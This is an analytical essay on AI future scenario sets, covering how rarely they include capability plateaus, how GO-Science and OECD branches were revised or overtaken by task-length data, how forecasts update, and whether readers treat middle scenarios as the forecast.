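Aaronson and Barak's set is the only one in the top row. The plateau in the OECD's set lasts less than five years, from soon after 2025 to mid-2030. The Centre for Future Generations' set has a plateau only in the ending where a last big training run disappoints, and it lasts a little over two years, from late 2026 to early 2029. Readers can use plateaus this brief to test a budget or a company's investment plans, but not to see what twenty years of stable AI would do to schools, professions or regulation. Almost nobody has written a scenario for the future in which a lasting plateau would matter most.

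Four sets have a branch whose name refers to a stall, plateau or fizzle, but "Stalled Progress" describes gradual improvement. Counting plateaus from titles or summaries alone would therefore give too high a number.

The plateau looks even rarer when we count branches. Two of the 65 branches are plateaus in every ending, and a third branch is a plateau in half of its endings, so the total is about 4%. This share isn't a probability, and it would be higher without Tegmark's twelve futures, but it shows roughly how rarely someone reading all the sets would find a world in which AI had stopped improving.

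The Centre for Future Generations' method shows how a set can be biased against such worlds before anyone writes a story. The think tank started from 512 combinations of answers, half of them with automated AI research. It lists pairs of answers as grounds for eliminating combinations, and two of these pairs apply only when research isn't automated. One pairs unautomated research with the lack of a method for making very capable AI share its developer's goals, because that problem matters less if AI stays weak. The other pairs it with an arms race between the United States and China, which the think tank considered unrealistic without automated research.

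Together, these two rules cut the number of combinations without automated research from 256 to 64 and keep all 256 combinations with it. The other eliminations remove the same fraction from both groups, so futures with automated research outnumber those without by four to one. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they left far less variety in the slower half of the possibilities when the remaining combinations were grouped into stories.

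The twelve sets are also not independent of one another. They come from ten publishers, because GO-Science and the World Economic Forum each have two. GO-Science used the same method for both editions, and the Centre for Future Generations wrote that GO-Science's choice of method had "further validated" its own. The Centre's staff also belonged to an informal network of scenario authors who criticised one another's drafts. Even if the sets were independent and randomly sampled, finding a plateau in three of twelve would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The tally therefore supports the claim that plateaus are uncommon in the best-known sets, but not a precise figure for the whole field.

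### Stories with a single pace

Some of the best-known writing about the future of AI isn't in the table because it follows one main course of events.

- *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells the story of AI year by year up to 2026. The Centre for Future Generations drew on it for ideas about which factors to track, but set it apart from the multi-branch work it had studied.
- *AI 2041* (Lee and Chen, 2021) contains ten short stories, each followed by a commentary. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor, and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan set them in different countries around the same date, so they depict ten places in one future.
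- *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible and that superintelligence could soon follow.
- *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, which separate only after AI has begun to automate its own development.
- *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends a treaty that delays superintelligence for about a decade.

None of the five depicts a plateau. A single story could depict one, and it might even be useful to an education ministry, but the best-known works of this kind are all about AI that keeps getting better. Three of the five come from Kokotajlo or his team, so the list reflects one influential group more than single-story writing in general.

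*AI 2041* is also the only work here from outside Europe and North America. The table has no set from a publisher in Asia, Africa or Latin America, although some of the institutions consulted more widely. CIGI's workshop was Canadian, but Hobbs and colleagues had input from the delegations of Brazil, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, among others, and the Millennium Project's network reaches well beyond the United States, where it is based. Even so, a country that imports its AI might divide the future by different events, such as losing access to foreign models, and a plateau could look quite different to a government hoping to catch up.

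### Do government foresight units write stalls more often?

Governments might be expected to include a stall more often than AI safety authors do, because officials have to plan for disappointment as well as success. Three sets in the table come from governments or an intergovernmental body: two from GO-Science and one from the OECD. Another three come from people who work mainly on the risks of advanced AI: Tegmark (a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute), Forethought and, less clearly, the Centre for Future Generations, which also covers other emerging technologies.

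One set in each group has a plateau, so the sample shows no difference, but reclassifying a single set could change that. If the disappointing training run in one ending isn't enough for a plateau, only the government group has one, though a single plateau placed at random among the six sets would fall in that group half the time. Counting Aaronson and Barak as safety authors would put the safety group ahead. Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when their essay appeared, but it reads more like an attempt to organise a public debate than a product of the safety field.

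All three government sets include a slowdown, but only one of the three sets by safety authors does, Forethought's. If slowdowns and plateaus count together, all three government sets have at least one, as do two of the three by safety authors. The difference is again due to one book, Tegmark's, which has neither.

Two of the five branches in the British GO-Science set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", depict a slowdown. They have the same pace of progress but differ in how widely people adopt AI and how well security measures contain the harm. GO-Science still lists continued growth in AI capabilities as a key finding, and expects that better products could bring gains even if the underlying progress slows a great deal. The set therefore covers slow progress more thoroughly than most, but excludes a complete halt.

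A larger difference is in format. Governments publish sets, while several of the most prominent works by safety authors are single stories. If *What 2026 Looks Like*, *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are counted alongside the sets, one in seven works by safety authors includes a plateau, compared with one in three by governments. This sample can't confirm that governments are more open to the idea of a stall, because if two plateaus were scattered at random over the ten works, governments would have at least one of them 53% of the time. It does suggest that a reader who follows only the safety literature is less likely to come across a plateau.

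### Do horizons of 2030 crowd out long timelines?

Six of the twelve sets end in 2030 or just before, so they cannot include an arrival more than 15 years away. Three sets end later, and two of those include a long timeline. The remaining three give no dates.

The effect has grown stronger because newer scenario sets still use 2030 as their horizon. When the World Economic Forum wrote about 2030 in 2018, the horizon was twelve years away, and a medium timeline would have fitted. For sets from 2026 it is four years away, so any AGI arrival they depict is a short timeline by definition. None of the thirteen branches that the OECD, the World Economic Forum and GO-Science published in 2026 depicts AGI arriving in 2033.

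As a result, medium timelines have become as rare as long ones. Only the Millennium Project and Forethought place AGI's arrival between 5 and 15 years ahead, and the Millennium Project's date is borderline. The shortage of medium timelines may matter more than the missing long ones. Erdil's median for full automation, 2040, falls in the medium range. A legislature that wants to know how a law passed now would hold up if AGI came in its third or fourth term has only one recent set to use.

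The latest dated arrival in any of the sets is Forethought's, at the end of 2045. Korinek's baseline, counted from 2023, is 2043. As recently as May 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. More than half of that expert's conditional probability therefore falls after every arrival in the table, and no published set in the sample lets a reader explore that prediction.

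It is harder to say whether the same authors would have written long timelines if they had looked further ahead. The Millennium Project's scenarios covered 31 years and still put AGI in the 2030s. Hobbs and colleagues were aware that AGI could arrive later, but their scenarios ended too early to show it. An institution could easily test this by keeping its 2030 scenarios and adding a page to each about 2045. In the branches where AI hasn't matched people by 2030, the authors would then have to decide whether it ever does.

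Short horizons don't have the same effect on plateaus. Two of the six sets that end by 2030 include one, compared with one of the other six. A short horizon makes a plateau easier to write because AI progress has to stall for only a few years. It also explains why most plateaus in the sample are so brief.

### What existing reviews have counted

No published review in this sample counts how often AI scenario sets include a plateau. The closest is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND publication, which covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenario analysis. The researchers describe it as a broad synthesis, not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the text. The researchers then revised it, correcting invented citations and overstated claims, and verified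 every reference.

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, even if the rate varies. They list several ways another AI winter could begin, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and government intervention. They also say that prolonged stagnation would change the strategic situation substantially, because questions about AGI timelines would recede and ordinary innovation policy would matter more, but they "do not develop that alternative scenario in detail."

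This is a reasonable limit for a review of AGI forecasting, but it is in some tension with the publication's own advice. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which preparation is inadequate. By their own account, prolonged stagnation is at least plausible and consequential.

They might reply that planning for demanding scenarios usually produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is true of some tools, such as a team that can evaluate new models, but not of decisions that a plateau would reverse, such as how detailed to make technical rules.

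*How digital will the future be?* (Bugeau, 2023), a review from a neighbouring field, examined 14 studies of how society might respond to climate change, containing 35 scenarios in total. Every scenario included digital technology, but none of the general studies, which covered society as a whole, included a breakthrough beyond the technologies in use today.

The average study in that review had 2.5 scenarios, and the average AI set in the table has 5.4, so AI authors have had more room for unusual branches. Climate planners left out the breakthrough, whereas most AI scenario authors left out the plateau, and each omitted branch would have been unremarkable in the other field.

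Bugeau studied only climate scenarios and published her review in 2023, so other long-range planning may have changed since then. If it hasn't, many plans that never mention AI already contain a version of the plateau. A pension forecast or transport strategy for 2050 that assumes today's technology in effect depicts a world where AI stopped improving. Such plans can't replace a plateau branch, though, because they don't describe what the world would be like after 24 years of getting used to AI at the level of 2026.

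## When should a branch be moved, dropped or added?

A scenario set goes out of date as dates pass, AI overtakes or falls short of the levels its branches describe, and forecasters change their minds. The best record of how authors respond comes from GO-Science, whose 2023 and June 2026 sets both describe 2030.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The first set began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how officials, with help from more than 70 experts, listed 27 factors that mattered to the future of AI and were hard to predict. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Low capability meant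 gradual improvement in AI that only responds to requests, and high capability meant an early form of AGI that could set its own goals.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes for conflicts and used the results to eliminate implausible combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted, and the team wrote up the final five as stories, each with a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

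The experts were choosing a diverse and interesting set, so their vote isn't evidence of which scenarios are likely. They also couldn't vote for a plateau, because the lowest option on the capability scale was gradual improvement. GO-Science listed further gains in capability "over the next few years" among the more certain trends, and assumed them to some extent in all five scenarios.

### What changed in the second edition

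For 2026, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption to make a sixth uncertainty. This would have doubled the combinations to 64, but GO-Science reports no new round of elimination and no new vote. It then rewrote the evidence and the five stories, and tested them in workshops and peer review. An annex pairs each new scenario with its closest predecessor.

| 2023 scenario | Capability score | 2026 scenario | Capability score | Main change |
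|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | AI no longer clearly disappoints |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | Progress slows instead of continuing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 | Many more firms adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | Safety score falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | – | No longer separate |
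| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3 | New |

GO-Science dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. It also moved the slowdown later. In the 2023 scenario, inaccurate and delayed products cause an "AI bust" in 2025, while in the 2026 version, the market correction comes in 2028 and progress slows after that year. Each downturn comes about two years after the scenario was written.

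The two stories share a capability score of 1 but describe very different technology. In the older one, AI in 2030 struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. In the newer one, it writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. GO-Science explains that the scores are relative to the present, so even a 1 means AI substantially more capable than 2026's. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 therefore doesn't mean weaker AI. The average capability score across the set also fell, from 3.6 to 2.6, during a period of rapid progress. Anyone who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the authors had grown more sceptical.

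Some of the changes had little to do with new evidence about AI. In 2023 the team deliberately left out favourable scenarios, and in 2026 it added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The number of scenarios stayed at five, so the team had to remove one, and it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both had the top capability score, but Unpredictable Advanced AI was about open-source models and also had the top access score, while Take-Off scores 2 for access. Open Frontier has open access but the lowest capability score. A department using the new set therefore has no branch in which anyone can download AI from the most capable of the three trajectories. Before dropping a branch, authors should check which combination of conditions the set would lose.

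The 2023 set also had a reserve list of "wildcards", which were possible but unlikely by 2030. One was an AI that repeatedly improved itself until it exceeded all humans at all tasks. In 2026, rapid self-improvement through automated AI research drives the main story of Take-Off, although the AI there outperforms experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, a slightly lower standard. A reserve list like this lets scenario writers keep track of a future with little work until it warrants a full branch.

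### Why does only one of the two institutions have a plateau?

The new set has two slowdowns and no plateau. Four months earlier, in an OECD paper published on 3 February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues had judged a plateau near current capability plausible. The difference can't be due to GO-Science not knowing their view, because it lists Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed its work or gave advice.

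The cut-off dates explain part of it. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, when the best AI could complete software tasks that take people a little over two hours, with a 50% success rate. GO-Science cites METR's figure of 12 hours for February 2026. By June, a plateau at the 2025 level was out of date. A set of scenarios can still include a plateau beginning in 2027, and the British evidence review contains the usual arguments for one, including scarce data and the limits of current designs.

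The two institutions also count progress differently. GO-Science counts better products as a gain in capability. Products improve in the OECD's stall too, but Hobbs and colleagues still call it a plateau because the underlying abilities stay flat. The same world could therefore be a plateau by the OECD's definition and slow growth by GO-Science's.

Their purposes also differ. Hobbs and colleagues asked which futures the evidence could not rule out, whereas GO-Science wanted "stretching" scenarios that challenge officials' assumptions. A stall could do that, although it may look too comfortable. GO-Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth, and a budget built on that expectation would fail in a stall.

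The 2023 set had no plateau either, so method and purpose probably explain the gap better than anything that happened in 2026. Users can widen the gap further, as the Department of Health and Social Care did when it adapted the new set. It took advanced AI as given and used only the three scenarios with higher capability. This helps the department look for extreme pressures on the health service, but leaves it no scenario for testing a staffing plan that relies on AI arriving on time.

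### Which of the OECD's branches are still possible?

Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario a task length for mid-2030, so readers can check the branches against events. The table uses their figures for software tasks at 50% reliability, and a day means 24 hours. The last two columns follow from their assumed doubling times, counted from October 2025, and from METR's figure of 12 hours in February 2026.

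| Scenario | Task length in mid-2030 | When this path reaches 12 hours | Doubling time needed after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Never | Already exceeded |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | Mid-2027 | 26 months |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | About March 2027 | 9.3 months |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | About February 2027 | 8.8 months or less |

AI reached 12-hour tasks about a year earlier than even the fastest path projected. It had already passed the stall scenario's four-hour limit by the month the OECD published that scenario, which is earlier than the May result for Anthropic's Mythos preview could establish. GO-Science's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three months, although its evidence review elsewhere gives a trend of seven months. METR's November estimate for Anthropic shows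 no sign of a slowdown since.

For software, "Progress Stalls" is therefore ruled out as written. "Progress Slows" remains possible only if progress nearly plateaus, because if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would reach two days in April 2027, three years earlier than in that scenario. "Progress Continues" now requires AI to improve more slowly than the old trend. So far, events fit "Progress Accelerates" best.

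The software results test only part of these scenarios. The stall also limits AI to three-minute tasks with a simulated robot arm and three hours of driving without human intervention, and progress in coding is weak evidence about either limit. The results also don't rule out a later halt, so authors should move the stall later instead of dropping it.

Slow Burn is harder to check because the result depends on a level of reliability that the scenario doesn't specify. According to GO-Science, AI in this scenario completes software tasks that would take an experienced person "days". If task lengths doubled every seven months from February 2026 until the end of 2028, when the slowdown starts, they would reach about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. That already meets the standard of "a month or longer" in the scenarios where progress continues, so the slowdown would come too late. But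 starting from the 3.1 hours that Mythos managed at 80% reliability gives about 67 hours, or eight working days, which fits GO-Science's description well.

GO-Science avoided tracking individual models because such details soon date, but as a result nobody can easily tell when the scenario has failed. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has the same weakness in its plateau scenario, where models in 2026 "still fumble basic reasoning tasks". A defender could call that correct on the strength of one embarrassing mistake. The OECD's four-hour figure was wrong within weeks, but readers could see that it was wrong.

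### When a date passes without arrival

So far, AI has overtaken the branches. The opposite can also happen, when a branch's date passes and the milestone hasn't arrived. The forecaster then removes the probability that belonged to the past and divides what is left by its total, so that it adds up to 100% again. Statisticians call this truncation:

new probability of a period = old probability ÷ (1 − probability of arrival by now)

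Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, for example, gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts before January 2029. If that doesn't happen, dividing the probability of each later period by the remaining 0.72 gives its updated probability.

| Period of arrival | Forecast in January 2026 | After no arrival by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 0% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
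| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% |

The probability of every remaining period is multiplied by about 1.4. If 10 of the last 24 percentage points stood for "never", the probability of "never" would rise to 14%.

With probability spread evenly within each term, the median moves from July 2031 to May 2033. It moves by 22 months while three years pass, so the expected date is still closer than before. The remaining wait doesn't always shrink, however. In the lognormal forecast used earlier, with a median wait of 4 years and σ = 1, the median remaining wait is 3.9 years after four years without arrival and 4.8 years after almost eight. A forecaster can therefore say for a decade that AI is "about four years away" without changing the model or making a mistake.

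The branches also need new dates. Dividing the remaining 72 points into thirds gives 24 each. The first third now runs from January 2029 to October 2031, with its branch in June 2030. The second runs to January 2037, with its branch in May 2033. The last third covers everything later, including "never". Its share of the probability has risen from 24% to a third. Each further period without arrival would raise it again, strengthening the case for splitting a late branch into late arrival and no arrival.

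Truncation also happens gradually. If the first 28 points are spread evenly over three years, ten uneventful months should cut the chance of arrival before January 2029 from 28% to about 22%. By November 2026, Kokotajlo instead put that chance above 50%. Truncation accounts only for the fact that AI hasn't arrived, and the evidence of faster progress outweighed that fact.

Evidence can also lower a period's probability. Suppose that by January 2029 progress has also been slow, and that slow progress is half as likely if AI is due in the next presidential term as if it is due later or never. Halving that term's 35 points before rescaling gives 32%, 24% and 44% for the three remaining periods, instead of 49%, 18% and 33%.

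The date of a predicted slowdown can also pass without one happening. An author in 2023 might have given a 30% chance to an AI slump by the end of 2025, 20% to one between then and 2030, and 50% to none. Once 2025 has passed without a slump, the chance of one by 2030 falls from 50% to 29% (20 ÷ 70). Moving the slump to 2028 may be right, but the author should also tell readers that the branch has become less likely. GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside its scope, so readers can't tell whether its slowdown branch became less likely when the bust of 2025 became the correction of 2028.

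### How "short" and "long" drift

Revisions are also hard to see when branches keep the same names. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has observed that "long" timelines have become short. Erdil had the longer timelines in the November debate with Kokotajlo, but his median of 2040 is only 14 years away, which few people would have called long a decade earlier.

Part of the drift comes from time passing. The AGI-like system that GO-Science imagined for 2030 had a medium timeline in 2023 and a short one by publication in April 2025. The rest comes from changing expectations. As forecast dates get earlier, people call a timeline "long" if it is later than most of their colleagues expect.

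Keeping the same branch labels when their dates move can hide a loss of range. An institution might have published short, medium and long branches in 2021 for 2030, 2045 and 2070, then updated them in 2026 to 2028, 2031 and 2038. The contents page would look the same, but the new set would cover 10 years instead of 40, and the "long" branch would no longer help a teacher-training college plan for 2050. Authors can prevent this by naming branches after dates and giving the date of the forecast beside them. When the meaning of a capability score of 1 changes, they also need to print the old and new meanings together.

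### Triggers for revision

Authors who decide case by case whether a branch has failed will be tempted to protect the ones they like. They can reduce the temptation by stating, when they publish the set, what would make them revise it.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A branch's arrival date passes without arrival | Drop the branch, rescale the others and redraw the bins |
| AI exceeds a branch's stated limit | Restart the branch from the current level and reconsider its probability |
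| The median moves by more than half the gap between two neighbouring branches | Redate every branch |
| A branch's probability falls below 5% | Drop it, unless it is the only branch in which an important policy fails |
| A future outside the set reaches 10% | Add it, and record what any merger removes |

Other thresholds are reasonable too, but these would at least have given clear answers in 2026. The January forecast produced branches around the start of 2028 and in July 2031, three and a half years apart, so the third trigger would have required a shift of more than 21 months. By April, Kokotajlo's own median had moved roughly 18 months, from December 2030 to about mid-2029, so the set could have stayed the same. By November it had moved at least 23 months, and every branch would have needed a new date. The second trigger would have applied to "Progress Stalls" almost immediately.

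A limit can act as a trigger only if it comes with a measure, a level of reliability and a date, as in "software tasks of four hours, at 50% reliability, in mid-2030". The triggers based on probability also need a forecast, and an institution that doesn't want to make one can name an outside survey to follow.

GO-Science wants its set to serve as a shared baseline across government, and frequent revision would undermine that if the health department tested its plans on one version and the Treasury on another. But scenarios go out of date if revision is too slow. The first edition was dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, so when the public first read its forecast of an "AI bust" in 2025, that year had already begun. A yearly review, with earlier changes only when a trigger is met, would limit both problems. Each version also needs a number and a complete list of changes. The annex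 to the second edition is close to such a list, but it gives Slow Burn's new score for access as 2, while the scenario itself gives 3.

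## Do readers take the middle branch for the forecast?

When a set has a slow, a medium and a fast branch, readers may take the medium one for the authors' prediction and the other two for its margin of error, even if the authors say that they are predicting nothing. The mistake matters most when the middle branch is far from what forecasters expect. A reader who settled on 2035, the middle one of Forethought's three dates for the full automation of AI research, would be years later than Kokotajlo and fifteen years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. (The milestones differ, but not by enough to close those gaps.)

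Scenario planners have worried for decades that readers will take the middle scenario for the forecast. Peter Schwartz, who once ran scenario planning at Shell, advised in his handbook *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against ending up with three scenarios, because people tend to treat the middle one as the most likely and plan for it alone. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, wrote new emissions scenarios in 2000, its team settled on four storylines partly so that readers would not single one out as the middle or the most likely, according to the IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines*. These are the judgements of experienced practitioners, and neither Schwartz nor the IPCC had tested them.

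### Evidence from shopping

The closest experiments are about consumers. In 1989, Simonson described the compromise effect, in which a product gains buyers when a new product makes it the middle option. His explanation was that people want reasons for their choices, and a middle option is easy to defend. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) generalized this to extremeness aversion, the tendency to find an option more attractive in the middle of a set than at one end. In their best-known experiment, people choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% took the $240 one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $240 camera's share rose when a competitor was added, which most models of rational choice rule out.

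*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied with the method by up to three times the average. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, by the same researchers, reports that the results depended heavily on an experiment's design and only slightly on the kind of people in it. Officials are therefore probably susceptible too, but the percentages from the camera experiment can't be applied to AI scenarios.

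Research on a related effect, the attraction effect, gives a reason for caution. Adding a clearly inferior product is supposed to raise the share of the product it most resembles, but *The Limits of Attraction* identifies only five studies that found this with products that weren't highly stylised, and reports that none of the five replicated. The compromise effect is a different phenomenon, so these failures don't refute it. They do suggest that context affects people more when they compare a few numbers in a table than when they examine the real thing. If so, someone who reads only a one-page summary of slow, medium and fast AI is more likely to take the middle one as the forecast than someone who reads all three stories.

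Shoppers also choose what they would like to own, while readers of scenarios are trying to work out what will happen, or what the authors think will happen. Readers who guess that the middle branch is the authors' best estimate are often right. If the three branches are the medians of equally likely bins, the middle branch is the median of the whole forecast and a sensible single date to plan for. The reader's only mistake is being too sure of it, because it represents a third of the probability.

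### Population and climate

Readers of the UN's population projections should take the medium variant as the forecast, because the UN intends it as one. It is the median of thousands of simulated futures. The high and low variants assume half a child more or less per woman, and by 2100 both lie outside the UN's 95% range for world population. Readers who give each variant a third of the probability therefore give the outer two far too much weight. The same applies to a set of AI scenarios only when it is based on a forecast, and most sets aren't.

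Climate scenarios are a closer match, since the IPCC also refused to say which of the scenarios it published in 2000 was most likely. It assigned them no probabilities and told readers not to interpret any of them as a mean or median. After users asked for a manageable number, the modelling teams picked one "marker" scenario to represent each family, as the IPCC explains. The panel's previous set had six scenarios, also an even number, yet climate modellers used one of the central ones, IS92a, in comparisons for the 1996 assessment.

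The set that followed, from around 2011, had four pathways, and many researchers and journalists described the highest, RCP8.5, as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, because RCP8.5 required an implausible increase in coal use. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that the pathway matched cumulative emissions up to then very closely. Many readers had taken this outer pathway for the forecast. Even when a set has no middle scenario, readers can treat one as the default, and a label such as "business as usual" may be enough to make them do so.

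This should worry people who write AI scenarios more than the camera experiment does, because it involved professionals reading real scenarios. But climate modellers had reasons to settle on one scenario that don't apply to a minister reading four stories about AI. Each run of a large model is expensive, and the modellers needed common inputs to compare results.

### Slow, moderate and rapid

The best-documented AI example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In summer 2025, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about three scenarios for the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

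| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of work take months or days |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home |

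The slow scenario is not a plateau by the standards of 2025. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first described it as one, reporting that the average expert gave a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked other groups of people about the same scenarios for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The table shows each group's average.

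| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts (52) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The superforecasters put "slow" first, and the public had it almost level with the moderate scenario, so people weren't simply favouring the middle. Being in the middle could still have added several points to the moderate scenario.

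The economists' 47.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they answered after reading that experts on the earlier panel had given the three scenarios averages of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%. Anyone unsure could stay close to those figures, so the second survey doesn't independently confirm the first.

Uneven progress also favours the middle scenario, because respondents had to choose the best overall match across research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. A world with brilliant automated scientists and clumsy robots fits neither "slow" nor "rapid" well, so people may call it "moderate" even though it looks nothing like the moderate scenario.

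The wording of the original LEAP question also caused a problem. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the institute asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

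A forecaster predicting how a panel will vote can give the moderate scenario the largest share while considering it the least likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks that slow and rapid progress are each 40% likely and moderate progress is 20% likely, and expects 60% of panellists to recognise whichever scenario comes true. If progress is slow or rapid, another 35% will call it moderate and 5% will choose the opposite extreme. If progress is moderate, 20% will call it slow and 20% will call it rapid. The forecaster should then predict average vote shares of 30% for slow, 40% for moderate and 30% for rapid.

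Yarrow Bouchard, the blogger who first noticed the wording, objects even more to the range of scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress, which pulls answers upwards, and that the lowest option should have been near-stagnation. A co-author of the report replied that "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the level it describes. If readers disagree this much about the lowest scenario in a range, they will also disagree about what the middle one means.

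We can't yet tell how much of the moderate scenario's share reflects what people believe and how much comes from its being the middle option. The author said the panel would include tests of framing. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked when the rapid scenario will arrive, a question with no middle option. If people give the rapid scenario a much higher or lower chance by 2030 on that question than on the three-way one, the format is affecting their answers.

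Karger and colleagues' survey allows one direct comparison between a middle branch and a forecast. For annual US growth in the late 2040s, the median economist predicted 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Their overall forecast was 2.5%, so a reader who took the middle branch for the forecast would overstate the growth they expected by 0.3 percentage points. The overall forecast was lower because the economists thought slow progress much more likely than rapid progress.

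Morningstar's article on the survey, *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, didn't settle on the middle either. Its headline rejects both extremes, but the article calls the growth figures for rapid progress "more provocative" and gives them more space than the others. This is only one article, but it suggests that planners may be drawn to the middle branch and journalists to the fast one.

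### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether people choose the middle scenario because they find it most likely or because it is in the middle by shifting all three definitions. They would add a stall below the institute's slow scenario and a more advanced scenario above its rapid one, then show each of three groups a different set of three consecutive levels, without the labels "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". Suppose people actually believe the five levels, from stall to beyond rapid, have probabilities of 10%, 25%, 40%, 20% and 5%.

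| Scenarios shown | If people report their beliefs | If only position matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stall, slow, moderate | 10%, 25%, 65% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 35%, 40%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Moderate, rapid, beyond rapid | 75%, 20%, 5% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

The researchers wouldn't need to know people's true beliefs in advance. The line between slow and moderate is the same in the first two versions, so if people report their beliefs, the top option's share in the first should equal the combined share of the middle and top options in the second, with both at 65%. If only position matters, the shares would be 25% and 70%. Real answers would probably fall between these cases, and the size of the gap would show how strong the position effect is.

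LEAP is large enough for this experiment. In February 2026, 231 experts answered its scenario question, which would allow three groups of 77. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points between two groups.

This would test survey respondents. To test readers, the researchers could give officials the same three runs as written scenarios, then ask which future the authors expect and how the officials would divide a budget among the three. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though it would cost less than writing most of the scenario sets it would help improve.

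### When the middle means "current trends continue"

Authors often define the middle branch as the continuation of current trends. This isn't a cautious assumption if the trend is exponential, though it sounds like one. Suppose AI can now complete one-hour tasks and the length doubles every seven months. Five years later, it can complete tasks of about 380 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. At half that pace, the task length reaches about 20 hours, and at twice that pace, about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work.

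Progress in the middle branch is twice as fast as in the slow branch and half as fast as in the fast one, but the resulting task lengths are far less evenly spaced. AI in the middle branch handles tasks about 20 times as long as in the slow branch, and AI in the fast branch handles tasks about 380 times as long as in the middle one. In the slow branch, AI handles tasks 20 times as long as today's, so a reader who takes "medium" or "trends continue" to mean modest improvement would be wrong even about that branch.

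The result also depends on which trend the author means. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every three months, as GO-Science's recent figures imply, it grows from one hour to a million hours in five years. An author who writes "current trends continue" should therefore state the doubling time and where it leads, in the same units for every branch.

### Changing the number, names and layout

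The traditional remedy is to use an even number of branches, which means writing another one. The history of climate scenarios suggests that this remedy is weak on its own. Readers can still treat one of the two central branches as the forecast, or the branch whose name sounds like the default.

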